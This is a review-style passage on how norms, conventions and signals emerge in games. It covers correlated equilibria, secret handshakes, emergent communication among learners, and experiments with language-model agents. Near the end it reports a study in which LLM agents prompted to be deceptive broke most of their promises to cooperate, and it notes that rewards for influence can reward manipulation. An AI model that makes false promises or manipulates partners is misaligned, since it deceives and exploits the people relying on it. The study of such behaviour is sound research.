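Gintis (2010), in *Social norms as choreography*, proposed that a norm is a "choreographer" that links people's moves to events in the world and so sets up a correlated equilibrium. Binmore views a norm as a device for selecting among the equilibria that a game already has. Gintis argued that this view leaves out most norms. For example, "stop at red" is not a possible strategy in a game without traffic lights.

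His example of property shows how much such a link can be worth. Two animals or people contest a territory worth 4, and an injury subtracts 6 from the payoff. (Gintis uses letters, so these numbers are illustrative.) Each can fight or back down. If both back down, they share the territory and get 2 each. If both fight, each is equally likely to win the territory or be injured, so each averages −1. This is a version of Chicken. In the only equilibrium that treats both sides alike, each fights two times in three and averages 0.67.

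The model can also include a rule that whoever arrived first fights and the latecomer backs down. If each side is equally likely to arrive first, following the rule earns 2 on average when everyone does so, and nobody gets hurt. Against people who follow the rule, someone who always fights would average 1.5 and someone who always backs down would average 1, so nobody gains by deviating. The opposite rule, under which the latecomer takes the territory, would be just as stable in theory, so property in this model meets the main conditions for a convention.

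Gintis sees two advantages in his account. One is that people need to know less. Aumann proved in 1987 that players who do the best they can given their beliefs will play a correlated equilibrium, provided they start from the same probabilities for everything that might happen. The conditions for a Nash equilibrium are much harder to meet.

The account's other advantage is that it leaves a place for morality, which Gintis illustrates with a chain of helpers. Each person in turn can give up 1 to give a needy stranger 3, and is then the next to need help from someone else. Helpers know only whether the stranger helped last time. Constant helping is an equilibrium if people always help those who helped and help the others two times in three. But someone who helps gives up 1 and later receives 3, while someone who refuses gives up nothing and later receives 3 two times in three. Both gain 2 on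 average, so a selfish person has no reason to prefer either. Gintis therefore adds a "normative predisposition", a willingness to follow the norm even at some personal loss, and in this example the slightest willingness would be enough.

Lahno agrees that the theory covers more norms than its predecessors. His main objection is that it takes for granted that people expect each other to follow the norm, which is what most needs explaining. Each person has a reason to obey only if the others will, and all of them know this, so nobody has a reason to begin. The deadlock would break if some people were known to follow the norm for its own sake. Lahno points out that the normative predisposition, which looks like such a motive, conflicts with the theory's own assumption that people do whatever best serves their preferences. Gintis also uses the predisposition only to explain why people obey at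 a personal sacrifice, not why they settle on the same equilibrium.

Gintis partly concedes the point. Where people disagree fundamentally about how their society works, he writes, they "do not dance to a choreographer's instructions". But the deadlock arises for people who reason from scratch. Agents that learn or imitate can gradually come to share expectations without first having a reason to, and researchers can use a model to show when this happens.

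### A rule for oneself and a belief about others

*Evolution of social norms and correlated equilibria* (Morsky and Akçay, 2019) models a norm as a prescription for how its holder should act on a signal and a description of how others will act. The signal need not mean anything. In *How superstitions spread* (2019), a University of Pennsylvania news release, Morsky calls the beliefs "made-up superstitions" that become real because everybody follows them.

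Puelma Touzel (2026), in *The fitness landscape of social norms in social dilemmas*, restates the model in reinforcement learning terms, with observations, policies and average rewards, and applies it to Chicken. With two signals and two moves, there are four prescriptions: follow the signal, do the opposite, always go and always stop. The same four can serve as descriptions, so pairing a prescription with a description gives 16 norms.

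A norm counts as rational if its prescription is a best reply to its description. With the payoffs above and a device that picks stop/stop 30 per cent of the time, four norms pass:

| What the norm prescribes | What it says others do | Average payoff when two holders meet |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the signal | Follow the signal | 2.65 |
| Do the opposite | Do the opposite | 1.75 |
| Always go | Always stop | 0 |
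| Always stop | Always go | 3 |

(Puelma Touzel counts twelve, but these include always going while expecting the other driver always to go, which is not a best reply.)

Morsky and Akçay proved that an evolutionarily stable norm must be consistent, meaning that its prescription is still a best reply when everyone holds the norm. Only the first two norms are consistent. Two drivers who always go, each expecting the other to stop, crash every time. Two who always stop do very well, but their beliefs about each other are false, and either could gain by going. A consistent norm can still be a bad one. Doing the opposite of the signal is consistent, but it earns less than the 2 points that drivers could get by ignoring the signals and choosing at random.

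Imitation then decides which norm spreads. Puelma Touzel uses a standard equation for this, the replicator dynamics, in which a norm's share x of the population changes at the rate

x × (the norm's average payoff − the population's average payoff).

When the device often tells both drivers to stop, the vast majority of starting mixtures of strategies lead to drivers following the signal. When it rarely does, a substantial share lead to drivers doing the opposite, because two drivers who nearly always receive different signals can avoid each other equally well by both obeying or both disobeying. Choosing at random is also stable in theory, but changing the population by one part in a thousand was enough to move it away from random choice.

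The greater the temptation to go, the less often any signal can get both drivers to stop. If L is the extra payoff for going when the other driver stops, the device can pick stop/stop with a probability of at most 1/(1 + 2L). In the example above, L is 1, so the limit is 1/3. If L rises to 2, the limit falls to 1/5.

Puelma Touzel derived the results from equations and did not train any agents. The link to learning comes from older work by Foster and Vohra and by Hart and Mas-Colell, who showed that players can reach correlated equilibria by learning from past play in simple ways. In Hart and Mas-Colell's procedure, a player shifts towards moves that would have earned more against the other player's past moves. Two such learners in the Prisoner's Dilemma end up defecting, because mutual defection is the game's only correlated equilibrium. They don't consider that a different move might have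 changed the other player's later moves, which is the effect tit-for-tat relies on.

This is also why theorists of signals prefer Chicken. Exchanging its two lowest payoffs turns it into a Prisoner's Dilemma, where going is always better and a red light is useless. In that sense Taiji and Ikegami were right about a single round of the dilemma, but their players had many rounds and could see all of each other's moves. Puelma Touzel suggests that agents in a whole population could likewise treat the moves of some pair in the last round as the signal for their own next move, so they would not need an outside device.

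### Conventions in populations of learners

Computer scientists began studying conventions in the 1990s. According to *Off-line synthesis of evolutionarily stable normative systems*, Yoav Shoham and Moshe Tennenholtz pioneered the design of norms before agents start work. They also studied how conventions can emerge among agents that switch to whichever action has recently earned them more. In 2007 Sandip Sen and Stéphane Airiau had reinforcement learners play against randomly chosen members of a population, so that no agent could get used to a single partner. The agents learned shared rules for situations such as choosing which side of the road to drive on.

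*Synthesising Evolutionarily Stable Normative Systems* (Morales, Wooldridge and colleagues, 2017) simulates cars at junctions. A car that stops gets 0.7, one that goes while the other stops gets 1, and both get 0 if they collide. The program starts with no list of dangerous situations. When it detects one, it creates four norms (never give way, give way to the right, give way to the left, always give way), assigns them to different cars, and lets the more successful ones spread.

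Here the signal is the side on which a driver sees the other car. If every car gives way to the right, each averages a payoff of (0.7 + 1)/2 = 0.85, while a car that never gave way would average 0.5 and one that always did would get 0.7. Giving way to the left is equally stable, so either rule could become the convention. A central program, not the cars, writes these rules, and the simulation only determines which of them lasts.

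Language models can settle on a convention without such help. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, repeatedly paired agents at random from a population of 24 copies of a model. In each encounter, both agents chose a "name" from a list of ten letters. If the names matched, each agent got 100 points, and otherwise each lost 50. An agent's prompt contained its last five encounters but did not mention the population. Three of the four models tested agreed on a single name by about round 15, and the oldest, Llama 2, took longer. Agents also reached agreement in populations of up to 200 or with lists of up to 26 letters.

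When the agents could choose from the whole alphabet, they always settled on the name "A", because nearly all of them chose it from the start. Populations could also favour a name that their individual members did not. In one test with only the letters Q and M, agents based on Llama 3.1 showed no real preference in their first encounter, choosing M 50.8 per cent of the time. By the third encounter, they chose it 56.3 per cent of the time.

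After two failed attempts to match a partner, the models' next choice depended on the order of the first two. An agent that had tried M and then Q went back to M 85 per cent of the time, while one that had tried Q and then M went back to Q only 45 per cent of the time. Random pairing then amplified the difference, because agents kept meeting others who already favoured M. Testing one agent at a time would not have revealed this preference.

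Ashery and colleagues also tried to overturn established conventions by adding agents that always used the other name. Experiments with people suggest that a committed minority of about 25 per cent can do this. The language models needed from 2 to 67 per cent, depending on the model and on which name was in place. The 2 per cent figure comes from a single agent in a population of 48 whose members remembered three encounters instead of five, so it is not quite comparable with the rest. Populations of Llama 3.1 abandoned the weaker name without any committed agents. A convention requires a real alternative, and for that model the weaker name hardly counts as one.

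Agents can also coordinate without forming a convention. In *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (2026), pairs of language models that can process images played a game in which one partner describes something for the other to identify. People who play such games tend to develop short names with a particular partner. The models succeeded without developing such names, but they used about 59 tokens (words or parts of words) per turn, compared with 7 for people.

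### Taking turns with a language model

In Ashery's game, no agent had a reason to prefer one name to another. In Battle of the Sexes, the players also want to coordinate, but they prefer different outcomes. People who play it repeatedly often take turns getting the outcome they prefer. Akata, Schulz and colleagues reported in *Playing repeated games with large language models* (2025) that GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, did not take turns.

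In one study, five language models played many types of two-player game for ten rounds each. GPT-4 earned 87 per cent of the highest score it could have reached in the Prisoner's Dilemma family, but this measures its own points, not how often it cooperated. It started by cooperating, but after a single defection by its partner it defected for the rest of the game, even if the partner cooperated from then on.

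In Battle of the Sexes, a player got 10 points if both chose its favourite, 7 if both chose the other's favourite, and 0 if they chose differently. GPT-4 played against a program that alternated between the two options, starting with GPT-4's favourite. GPT-4 chose its own favourite every time, so the two matched in only half the rounds and GPT-4 earned 50 points. Following the alternation would have earned it 85. Sticking to one option can earn more against a partner that eventually gives in, but this program kept alternating whatever GPT-4 chose.

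When Akata and colleagues asked GPT-4 to predict the other player's moves, it did so correctly from round five onwards, and from round three when it was only observing the game, but it didn't use these predictions to choose its own moves. When they prompted it to predict first and then choose, it began to alternate from round five and matched its partner in 80 per cent of rounds. The same prompt improved coordination with human players in an experiment with 195 participants.

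Other works still cite this failure. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) presents it as the finding for coordination games, and *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) calls it an early sign that better reasoning does not guarantee better collective outcomes. But GPT-4 is an old model, and the evidence on newer models is mixed. In *FAIRGAME* (2025), pairs of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents coordinated almost perfectly in a repeated Battle of the Sexes, while GPT-4o pairs did moderately well and Llama 3.1 405B pairs remained largely uncoordinated. These figures measure only how often choices matched, so we cannot tell from them whether the successful pairs took turns or one partner always gave way.

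Agents that alternate between moves are not necessarily taking turns. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) had pairs of Qwen and Granite models, from Alibaba and IBM, play four games without exchanging messages. Most of the agents switched moves after every round, whatever the game. In the version of Chicken, both players alternated perfectly in 583 of 600 Qwen pairs, but 88 per cent of those pairs did so in step, with both players giving way in one round and both refusing in the next. The other 69 pairs took turns giving way. Among the Granite models, 107 of the 526 perfectly alternating pairs took turns.

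These models alternated moves but had no way to decide who should start. Two copies of the same model with the same prompt will often open with the same move, and if both then alternate, they will keep matching each other in every round. A coin toss, or a rule that player 1 goes first, would solve this. So the old failure has not disappeared, although none of these tests covers the leading models of late 2026.

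### When following a signal costs something

Agents in Ashery's populations share a rule that they apply to partners they have never met and drop when enough others do, so it can reasonably be called a convention. For Bicchieri, a social norm also requires a conflict between private and common interest, which this game lacks. No agent could gain by breaking the rule, and none had to consider what others thought it ought to do. Some researchers define norms more broadly. *Norm Emergence through Conflict-Blocking Interactions in Industrial Internet of Things Environments* defines a norm as a situation in which all agents play the same equilibrium of a coordination game, so every settled convention of this kind counts as a norm.

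Chicken is a harder case because the players disagree about who should give way. A driver at a red light would rather have a green one, but in a correlated equilibrium stopping is still the driver's best choice, so obeying the signal requires no sense of duty. The objection therefore applies to these models too, but it also suggests how to go beyond them.

Suppose the device picks stop/stop half the time, above the limit of 1/3. If everyone obeys, each driver averages 2.75 points, more than is possible in any correlated equilibrium of this kind. But a driver told to stop expects 2.33 points from stopping and 2.67 from going. Drivers will obey only if they care enough about following the rule to give up a third of a point. Gintis calls this a normative predisposition. If the device always tells both drivers to stop, they get 3 points each, but each must give up a full point to obey. In a single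 round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player must give up 2 points for mutual cooperation.

An experimenter could train agents on signals whose probability of stop/stop is below the limit, then gradually raise that probability. Agents that only follow a convention should start to disobey once it passes the limit, at least in one-off encounters with strangers, where disobedience has no later consequences. Agents that keep stopping after they have had time to learn what going would earn them would be better candidates for having a social norm, though the experimenter would still need to rule out altruism.

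## Signals that acquire meaning through learning

Traffic lights and coin tosses are signals from outside the game, but agents can also send their own. These signals start as meaningless symbols and can acquire meaning through learning or evolution. Evolving agents have temporarily given meaning to signals sent before a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, even though a simple argument from game theory implies that this cannot work.

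### Why defectors want to be believed

Economists use the term "cheap talk" for messages that don't directly affect payoffs or commit anyone to an action. Suppose one such message made its receiver more likely to cooperate in a one-shot game with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. A player who plans to cooperate would want to send it, because that player gets 3 instead of 0 if the receiver cooperates. A player who plans to defect would gain even more, getting 5 instead of 1. Both therefore send the message, so the receiver learns nothing from it about the sender's plans and may as well ignore it. Even if the receiver believed the message, it would get a higher payoff by defecting.

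Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, describe two properties that make a statement of intent credible. A statement is "self-signaling" if the speaker wants others to believe it only when it is true, and "self-committing" if being believed gives the speaker a reason to carry it out. "I'm going to the opera" has both properties in Battle of the Sexes, but "I will cooperate" has neither in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma.

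The Stag Hunt falls in between. In a version that Farrell and Rabin take from Aumann, two stag hunters get 9 each and two rabbit hunters get 7 each. If they choose differently, the rabbit hunter gets 8 and the stag hunter gets nothing. A promise to hunt stag is self-committing, but a hunter who has already decided on rabbits would still like the other to believe it, because a partner who goes after stag leaves more rabbits. Aumann concluded that talk is useless in this game, but Farrell and Rabin suspect that it would help a good deal.

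The same goes for the Stag Hunt inside the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, where a permanent defector would like to pass for a tit-for-tat player.

Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that when interests partly coincide, vague messages can be credible even when precise ones are not. Farrell and Rabin illustrate this with a job applicant who wants to seem somewhat abler than she is. Suppose ability is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, and she would like the employer's estimate to be 0.1 too high. The employer cannot trust exact figures, because she would inflate them. But she can truthfully report "low" for abilities below 0.3 and "high" for the rest, which leads the employer to estimate 0.15 or 0.65. At an ability of exactly 0.3 she would like an estimate of 0.4, which is equally far from both, so she has no reason to lie on either side of the boundary. If she wanted to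 exaggerate by 0.25 or more, no informative message would be possible.

Communication can fail even if both sides want the same thing. If the receiver ignores every message, the sender may as well send them at random, and if the messages are random, the receiver is right to ignore them. Every cheap-talk game has this "babbling" equilibrium. Farrell and Rabin find it absurd for people who share a language such as English, since they can start from the usual meanings of words. Agents without a language have no such starting point. Even so, Skyrms's book *Signals* reports that evolving populations do not settle on ignoring the signals, at least where interests coincide and the states to be reported are equally likely. Players in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma do not have this common interest.

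### The secret handshake

The babbling argument assumes that liars are ready as soon as a message begins to work. In an evolving population they first have to appear, which leaves time for a trick that the economist Arthur Robson described in *Efficiency in evolutionary games* (1990). With the customary payoffs, it works like this:

1. Everyone defects and gets 1.
2. A few mutants send a signal that nobody has used before. They cooperate with anyone who sends it back and defect on everyone else. If they make up a share x of the population, they average 1 + 2x, because they get 3 from each other and still get 1 from the defectors.
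3. The mutants spread, and cooperation spreads with them.
4. A mimic appears that sends the signal and then defects. It gets 5 from every handshaker and averages 1 + 4x. If mimics make up a share y, the handshakers now average only 1 + 2x − y.
5. The mimics replace the handshakers. Everyone defects again, and the signal no longer means anything.

Robson concluded that the one-shot dilemma allows cooperation temporarily but not permanently.

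Mimics do much worse in Aumann's Stag Hunt. The handshakers average 7 + 2x − 7y and the mimics 7 + x, so the handshakers stay ahead as long as they are more than seven times as common as the mimics. A rare mimic dies out, even though "I will hunt stag" is not self-signaling. Skyrms (2002), in *Signals, Evolution and the Explanatory Power of Transient Information*, found that free signals greatly change which starting populations end up at which equilibrium of the Stag Hunt. The information that causes this change can be present while the population is evolving and disappear once it settles.

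Repeating the Prisoner's Dilemma also protects the handshake from mimics. If handshakers play tit-for-tat with each other and defect on everyone else, then with δ = 0.9 they average 10 + 20x − y over a whole game, while mimics average 10 + 4x, where x and y are the population shares of handshakers and mimics. Mimics therefore earn more only if they are more than 16 times as common as handshakers. Robson thought this seemed to make cooperation "ultimately inevitable". That is probably too strong, because García and van Veelen's unconditional cooperators can still drift in among the reciprocators and let defectors return. A new handshake could then start the process again.

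New handshakes can restore cooperation in the one-shot game too. In *Cooperation, Secret Handshakes, and Imitation in the Prisoners' Dilemma*, Wiseman and Yilankaya (1999) studied the resulting cycle between cooperation and defection for signals that reduce the sender's payoff. In the limit as mutations become rare, the population cooperates half the time on average. This is the expected result if each phase lasts until a single mutation ends it and both kinds of mutation are about equally likely. In the 2001 published version, they state only that cooperation occurs a positive fraction of the time.

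### Automata that talk before they play

In *Communication and cooperation* (Miller, Butts and Rode, 2002), handshakes evolved among players that had not been programmed to use them. Each player was a finite automaton with four internal states. In each state, the automaton either sent one of two tokens or settled on its final move, and the token it received determined its next state. An automaton that had settled on a move sent a blank token, which revealed that it had decided but not which move it had chosen. The two players exchanged tokens simultaneously until both had decided, then played a single round for the usual payoffs. An automaton that never decided lost 5 points, which discouraged endless conversation.

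The simulation started with 50 random automata. In each generation, every automaton played every other once and could identify its partner only by the tokens. To fill each place in the next generation, the program drew two automata at random, copied the one with the better average score, and mutated the copy half the time.

Miller and colleagues reasoned that there should be no systematic cooperation, and for most of the run there was almost none, but occasionally it broke out. They defined an outbreak as a period when at least 10 per cent of games ended in mutual cooperation. A run of 5,000 generations had 3.5 outbreaks per thousand generations, lasting 4.5 generations on average, so the population was above the threshold only 1.6 per cent of the time. In a run ten times as long, the gaps between outbreaks ranged from 2 to 1,537 generations, with a median of about 155. When Miller and colleagues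 switched off selection and left only random mutation, cooperation fluctuated wildly without distinct outbreaks, so chance alone does not explain the pattern.

The outbreaks follow Robson's steps, and the mutants arise through changes to the automata's states. Most of the time, the population consists of automata that defect at once without sending a token. These automata never leave their first state, so mutations can accumulate in the other states without affecting their scores. If a mutation then changes the first state, the others come into use. Occasionally this produces a handshaker, an automaton that opens with a token, cooperates if it gets one in return and defects if it gets a blank. A lone handshaker earns the same as the silent defectors, but two of them earn 3 from each other, and their type spreads quickly. A single mutation can then produce a mimic by changing a handshaker's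 final cooperation to defection while leaving the rest of the handshake intact.

Conversations were longest at the start of an outbreak of cooperation, then shortened more slowly than cooperation collapsed. The automata therefore kept exchanging tokens after the tokens had stopped signaling cooperation, so counting tokens would have overestimated how much they were communicating.

Miller and colleagues also tried automata with 3 to 12 states and languages of one to four tokens. On average, one more state added about 8 cooperative generations per thousand, and one more token added about 12. Larger automata often exchanged two or three tokens before cooperating. Miller and colleagues suspect that these exchanges are harder to mimic because a mutation is more likely to break another part of them. Their fitted equation still gives only about 112 cooperative generations per thousand for the largest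 automata with the most tokens. Automata with two states defected because they would need a third state to send a token and then choose between two moves.

*The Co-evolution of Costly Signaling and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Abolhasani, Moghimi-Araghi and Salahshour, 2026) reports more persistent cooperation in one-shot games with 100 signals, each costing up to half a point. Agents inherit a tendency to send particular signals and a list of signals they respond to by cooperating. In a population of 1,800 playing the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation never took over or died out, but the most common outcome was one agent cooperating while the other defected, and mutual cooperation was comparatively rare. Signals that attracted cooperation also attracted exploiters and became less common as new signals spread. In the Stag Hunt, nearly all agents cooperated and the population settled on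 a few low-cost signals.

Abolhasani and colleagues also wrote a simplified mathematical version that treats the signals agents send as independent of how they respond to them. It predicts no lasting cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but it leaves out inheritance. Offspring get their signals and their responses from the same parent, so an agent that sends a rare signal is likely to cooperate with others that send it. The signal is informative because its senders are mostly relatives, and it stops being informative once mimics are common.

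### Codes made of moves

Agents can signal through their moves in the iterated game, without a separate channel. In the 2004 tournament, Southampton's programs recognised one another from their opening moves. Five moves allow 32 codes and ten allow 1,024, so moves alone can carry many different signals.

Unlike cheap talk, signals made of moves affect the players' scores. If two copies of a program both defect twice in the opening moves they use to recognize each other, each gives up 4 points compared with cooperating from the start. This loss is small in a long game, but an unfamiliar program may treat the same two defections as an attack and retaliate. Recognition also has to gain more points than the signal loses, as it did for the Southampton programs whose partners let them win.

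The Southampton team designed its code, so these entries show that moves in the game can serve as signals, but not that learners would discover any. The entries were also safe from mimics because the tournament did not breed new programs from successful ones, and other entrants presumably did not know the code. In an evolving population, a program that copied the right opening could have collected 5 points a round from partners that kept cooperating. Knight's evolved handshakes are better evidence that such codes can arise without a designer.

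### Reinforcement learners that negotiate

Reinforcement learners must learn signals and responses separately, because they do not inherit matching ones from a common parent. The sender has to learn that sending a symbol raises its reward, and the receiver has to learn that responding to the symbol raises its own. Until one of them has begun to learn this, the other has little to learn from.

*Emergent Communication through Negotiation* (Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018) tested whether two such learners could develop a language while dividing up peppers, cherries and strawberries. Each game had up to five items of each type, and each agent had its own private values for them. The agents took turns proposing a division until one accepted the other's latest proposal. If they did not agree within a randomly set limit of 4 to 10 turns, both got nothing. They could have two channels, one showing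 each agent's actual proposals, which became binding if accepted, and the other carrying non-binding strings of arbitrary symbols. When the proposal channel was closed, an agent had to accept or reject an offer it could not see.

| What the agents could exchange | Selfish agents | Agents rewarded for the joint total |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| Arbitrary symbols | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| Symbols and proposals | 0.87 | 0.92 |

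In negotiation games studied by Cao and colleagues, selfish agents gained nothing from symbols alone and mostly repeated a single one, but they negotiated fairly when they could see each other's proposals. Agents that were each given the sum of both agents' rewards used the symbols to come close to the best possible division. Cao and colleagues took this as evidence that language needs cooperation to emerge. They suspected that playing one-off games also contributed to the selfish agents' failure, because an agent that misled its partner could not suffer for it later.

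Noukhovitch and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Communication under Competition*, showed that this conclusion was too broad. In their game, a sender sees a target on a circle and sends a message, and a receiver then picks a point. The receiver's target lies a fixed angle away from the sender's, and each wants the point to be close to its own target. At 0° their interests coincide, and at 180° they are directly opposed. Ordinary reinforcement learners learned to communicate when their interests only partly conflicted, but they communicated less as the angle grew, and hardly at all from 120° upwards.

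A receiver that knows the sender's target exactly will pick its own target, which misses the sender's by the angle between the two. A receiver that knows nothing will miss the sender's target by 90° on average. Full disclosure therefore benefits the sender only if the two targets are less than 90° apart.

Noukhovitch and colleagues also returned to the negotiation game and found that communication emerges only if both agents benefit from it. After they changed the game slightly, selfish agents learned to communicate. Selfish learners can therefore develop a code if each gains from being understood. The one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't meet this condition, because a defector gains only when the other player misunderstands.

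### Messages that nobody reads

Agents can look as if they are communicating when they are not. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, propose two requirements. "Positive signaling" means that an agent's messages depend on what it has observed or is about to do. "Positive listening" means that messages change what the receiver does. A common measure of the first is speaker consistency, the statistical dependence between an agent's own messages m and actions a:

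SC = Σ p(a, m) log [p(a, m) / (p(a) p(m))].

If an agent chooses two moves equally often and always announces its choice, SC is log 2, or about 0.69. If its messages are unrelated to its moves, SC is 0.

Lowe and colleagues let pairs of reinforcement learners send each other free messages before each round of a simple game. The agents never learned to communicate under any fixed payoff table, because each could adapt to the other's habitual move and messages had little to add. When the payoffs changed at random every round, the agents' messages began to match their moves, with a speaker consistency (SC) of about 0.20 in games with two moves each. But when the researchers replaced every message with a random one before it reached the other agent, the SC of the original messages was still about 0.20, even though the other agent could not have been using them.

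Each agent used the same network layers to choose its move and its message, so the message carried some information about the move. When the two choices were made by separate networks, speaker consistency (SC) fell to 0.03. An experimenter who looked only at the senders would have wrongly concluded that the agents had developed a language.

Cutting the channel after training is also an unreliable check, because neural networks often perform badly on unfamiliar input. Silence may therefore disrupt an agent that learned nothing from the messages. Lowe and colleagues recommend keeping the situation fixed, substituting each possible message in turn and measuring how the receiver's choice changes. In their random two-move games, changing the message made practically no difference about nine times out of ten. The receiver could already predict the sender's move from the payoffs.

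During an outbreak of cooperation, the tokens sent by Miller's handshakers pass both tests, because they distinguish handshakers from silent defectors and change what the receiver does. Once mimics dominate, a token no longer predicts cooperation, although the remaining handshakers still respond to it.

If agents do not influence each other through messages, a designer can reward them for doing so. In 2019 Natasha Jaques and colleagues gave agents a bonus for changing what others did. Each agent estimated how another would have acted after receiving a different message, and its bonus grew with the difference. They tested this in sequential social dilemmas, conflicts between private and common interest played out through many small actions in a simulated world. Lazaridou and Baroni (2020) report in *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* that self-interested agents made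 no good use of cheap talk without the bonus. Agents given the bonus performed better in several settings.

A bonus for influence can reward influence that harms the receiver. Noukhovitch and colleagues distinguish communication, which benefits both sides, from manipulation, in which the sender gains at the receiver's expense. In Miller's simulation, a mimic's token strongly influences a handshaker and would earn the full bonus. The receiver may eventually learn to ignore such a sender, but until then the measure does not distinguish manipulation from communication.

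Eccles and colleagues (2019), in *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents directly for positive signaling and positive listening. This can help learners that would otherwise never start communicating. But because the training targets what the tests measure, passing them is no longer evidence that the game itself gave the agents a reason to communicate.

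### Tokens that change the score

Kölle, Hager and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Cooperation in Quantum Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Using Communication*, compared several ways for Q-learners to exchange messages in the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma. The agents used simulated quantum circuits in place of ordinary neural networks, played games of 50 rounds and could see both players' previous moves. Agents that learned to send their own two-bit messages mostly defected, much like agents without any channel. But agents using the best version of a method called Mutual Acknowledgment Token Exchange (MATE) reached mutual cooperation in more than 87 per cent of rounds.

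Agents using MATE follow a fixed procedure after each round. If an agent estimates that its situation has not got worse, it sends the other agent a token, which adds to the other's reward. The receiver then does the same check on its own situation, including the token. It sends back a positive token if its situation has not got worse, and otherwise a negative one that reduces the first agent's reward.

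For example, suppose that agents count any payoff of 2 or more as satisfactory and that a token is worth 1 point. Two cooperators each receive a token and a positive reply, so each one's payoff rises from 3 points to 5. A lone defector sends a token to its victim, raising the victim's payoff from 0 to 1. The victim is still dissatisfied, so it sends back a negative token. Two defectors are both dissatisfied and send nothing.

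| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 5, 5 | 1, 4 |
| **A defects** | 4, 1 | 1, 1 |

Cooperation is now the best reply to a cooperator and no worse than defection against a defector, so the agents are no longer learning in a Prisoner's Dilemma. This table simplifies MATE, whose test of satisfaction changes as the agents learn, but the tokens enter the rewards in the same way.

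The tokens carry information, since whether an agent sends one depends on how well it is doing, and the reply depends on the token. But the designers wrote these rules, and the agents learn only which moves to make. In Kölle's experiments, the agents did not observe the tokens when choosing a move, so they could not respond to a token as a message and could learn only from the reward it brought. The negative reply works like an automatic fine for exploitation, which the victim imposes without losing any reward.

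Agents in MATE also lose no points by sending positive tokens, so two cooperators create extra points for each other in every round. Kölle and colleagues tried a version of "gifting" in which the giver loses as much as the other agent gains. The agents soon stopped giving and went back to mutual defection.

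## Promises and explanations in a language the agents already have

People and language models already share a language in which they can promise to cooperate, explain a defection or propose a fresh start, whereas automata and reinforcement learners must first give their signals a meaning. People who can talk before playing cooperate much more, even though in theory talking should not help in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, because a defector would make the same promises as a cooperator.

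### Why talk helps people

*Conversation and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Sally, 1995) pooled experiments from 1958 to 1992 and found that communication raised cooperation significantly. *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Balliet, 2010) later combined 45 effect sizes and found that average cooperation was about one standard deviation higher with communication than without it (d = 1.01). Face-to-face discussion had a much larger effect (d = 1.21) than written messages (d = 0.46). Communication also helped more in larger groups.

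Talk most likely helps in one-shot dilemmas because people bring social norms into the laboratory. In *Covenants without Swords*, Bicchieri (2002) considered two explanations, that discussion strengthens group identity and that it activates social norms, and argued for the second. Promises fit her later definition of a social norm well, because a promise makes clear which rule applies and gives each player reason to expect the other to follow it.

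Promises cannot be the whole explanation, though. In *Encouraging cooperation*, participants discussed something unrelated to the coming dilemma, so they had no occasion to make promises about it. They still cooperated more if they had discussed a coordination task with real consequences, which seems to have primed cooperative norms. Merely sorting people into groups had a fairly weak effect.

Bochet, Page and Putterman (2002), in *Communication and Punishment in Voluntary Contribution Experiments*, found that communication raised contributions to a common fund more than punishment did. Only communication significantly raised people's earnings, because punishment is costly.

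### Mistake or betrayal

Talk also helps when players make errors. Suppose one move in ten goes wrong, and a partner means to cooperate in nine rounds out of ten. The partner then defects by mistake in 0.9 × 0.1 = 9 per cent of rounds and on purpose in 0.1 × 0.9 = 9 per cent. For a player who sees only the moves, any given defection is equally likely to be a mistake or deliberate. Retaliating against a mistake can start a feud, and forgiving a deliberate defection may invite another. The player could tell the two apart if the partner truthfully said what it had meant to do.

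In *I'm just a soul whose intentions are good* (Arechar, Dreber and colleagues, 2017), people played a repeated game in which errors changed some of their moves, and they could tell each other which move they had intended. Most messages were honest, although most participants lied at least occasionally. Talk raised cooperation when the returns to cooperation were high and reduced it when they were lower. Arechar and colleagues concluded that cheap talk helps only when players already have a selfish reason to cooperate. If a norm of honesty alone explained the effect, talk should have helped at both levels of return.

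Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, gave language models a similar problem. All their agents ran on Gemma 3, an open Google model, in its 12-billion-parameter version. Pairs played 30 rounds for the customary payoffs, and the program reversed each chosen move with 10 per cent probability. The agents read in their prompt that unintended moves could happen and that there was a 70 per cent chance of another round. That chance is just above the two-thirds that tit-for-tat needs to deter cheating when nobody makes mistakes. In half the games, each agent could send its partner one sentence per round, which the partner read before the next move.

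Some agents' prompts included a line describing their character. Benevolent agents were told that they cared about their partner's payoff as much as their own and did not wish to deceive, but would defend their score against exploitation. Deceptive agents were told that they cared more about their own payoff and could consider misleading their partner. Neutral agents had no such line. Each pairing of characters played 15 games with messages and 15 without.

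After mutual defection, neutral agents returned to cooperation 9 per cent of the time without messages and 22 per cent of the time with them. This difference matters because cooperation resumes most easily if both agents return in the same round. If they decided independently, this would happen about 0.8 per cent of the time without messages (0.09²) and 5 per cent with them (0.22²). Messages can raise the rate further by letting the agents agree on when to return.

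In a sample game without messages, one agent defected in round 6 to test its partner. The two then retaliated out of step, each returning to cooperation just as the other defected. By round 20 both had stopped trying to cooperate, and they defected until the end. In a sample game with messages, both agents defected in rounds 16 and 17. One then wrote, "I hope we can both cooperate moving forward", and both cooperated again in round 18.

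How useful such a message is depends on how often its sender tells the truth. The table's last column combines the rate of broken promises with the 10 per cent error rate.

| Character | Promises of cooperation broken on purpose | Chance that a defection after a promise was an error |
|---|---|---|
| Benevolent | 0% | 100% |
| Neutral | 1.1% | 91% |
| Deceptive | 84% | 2% |

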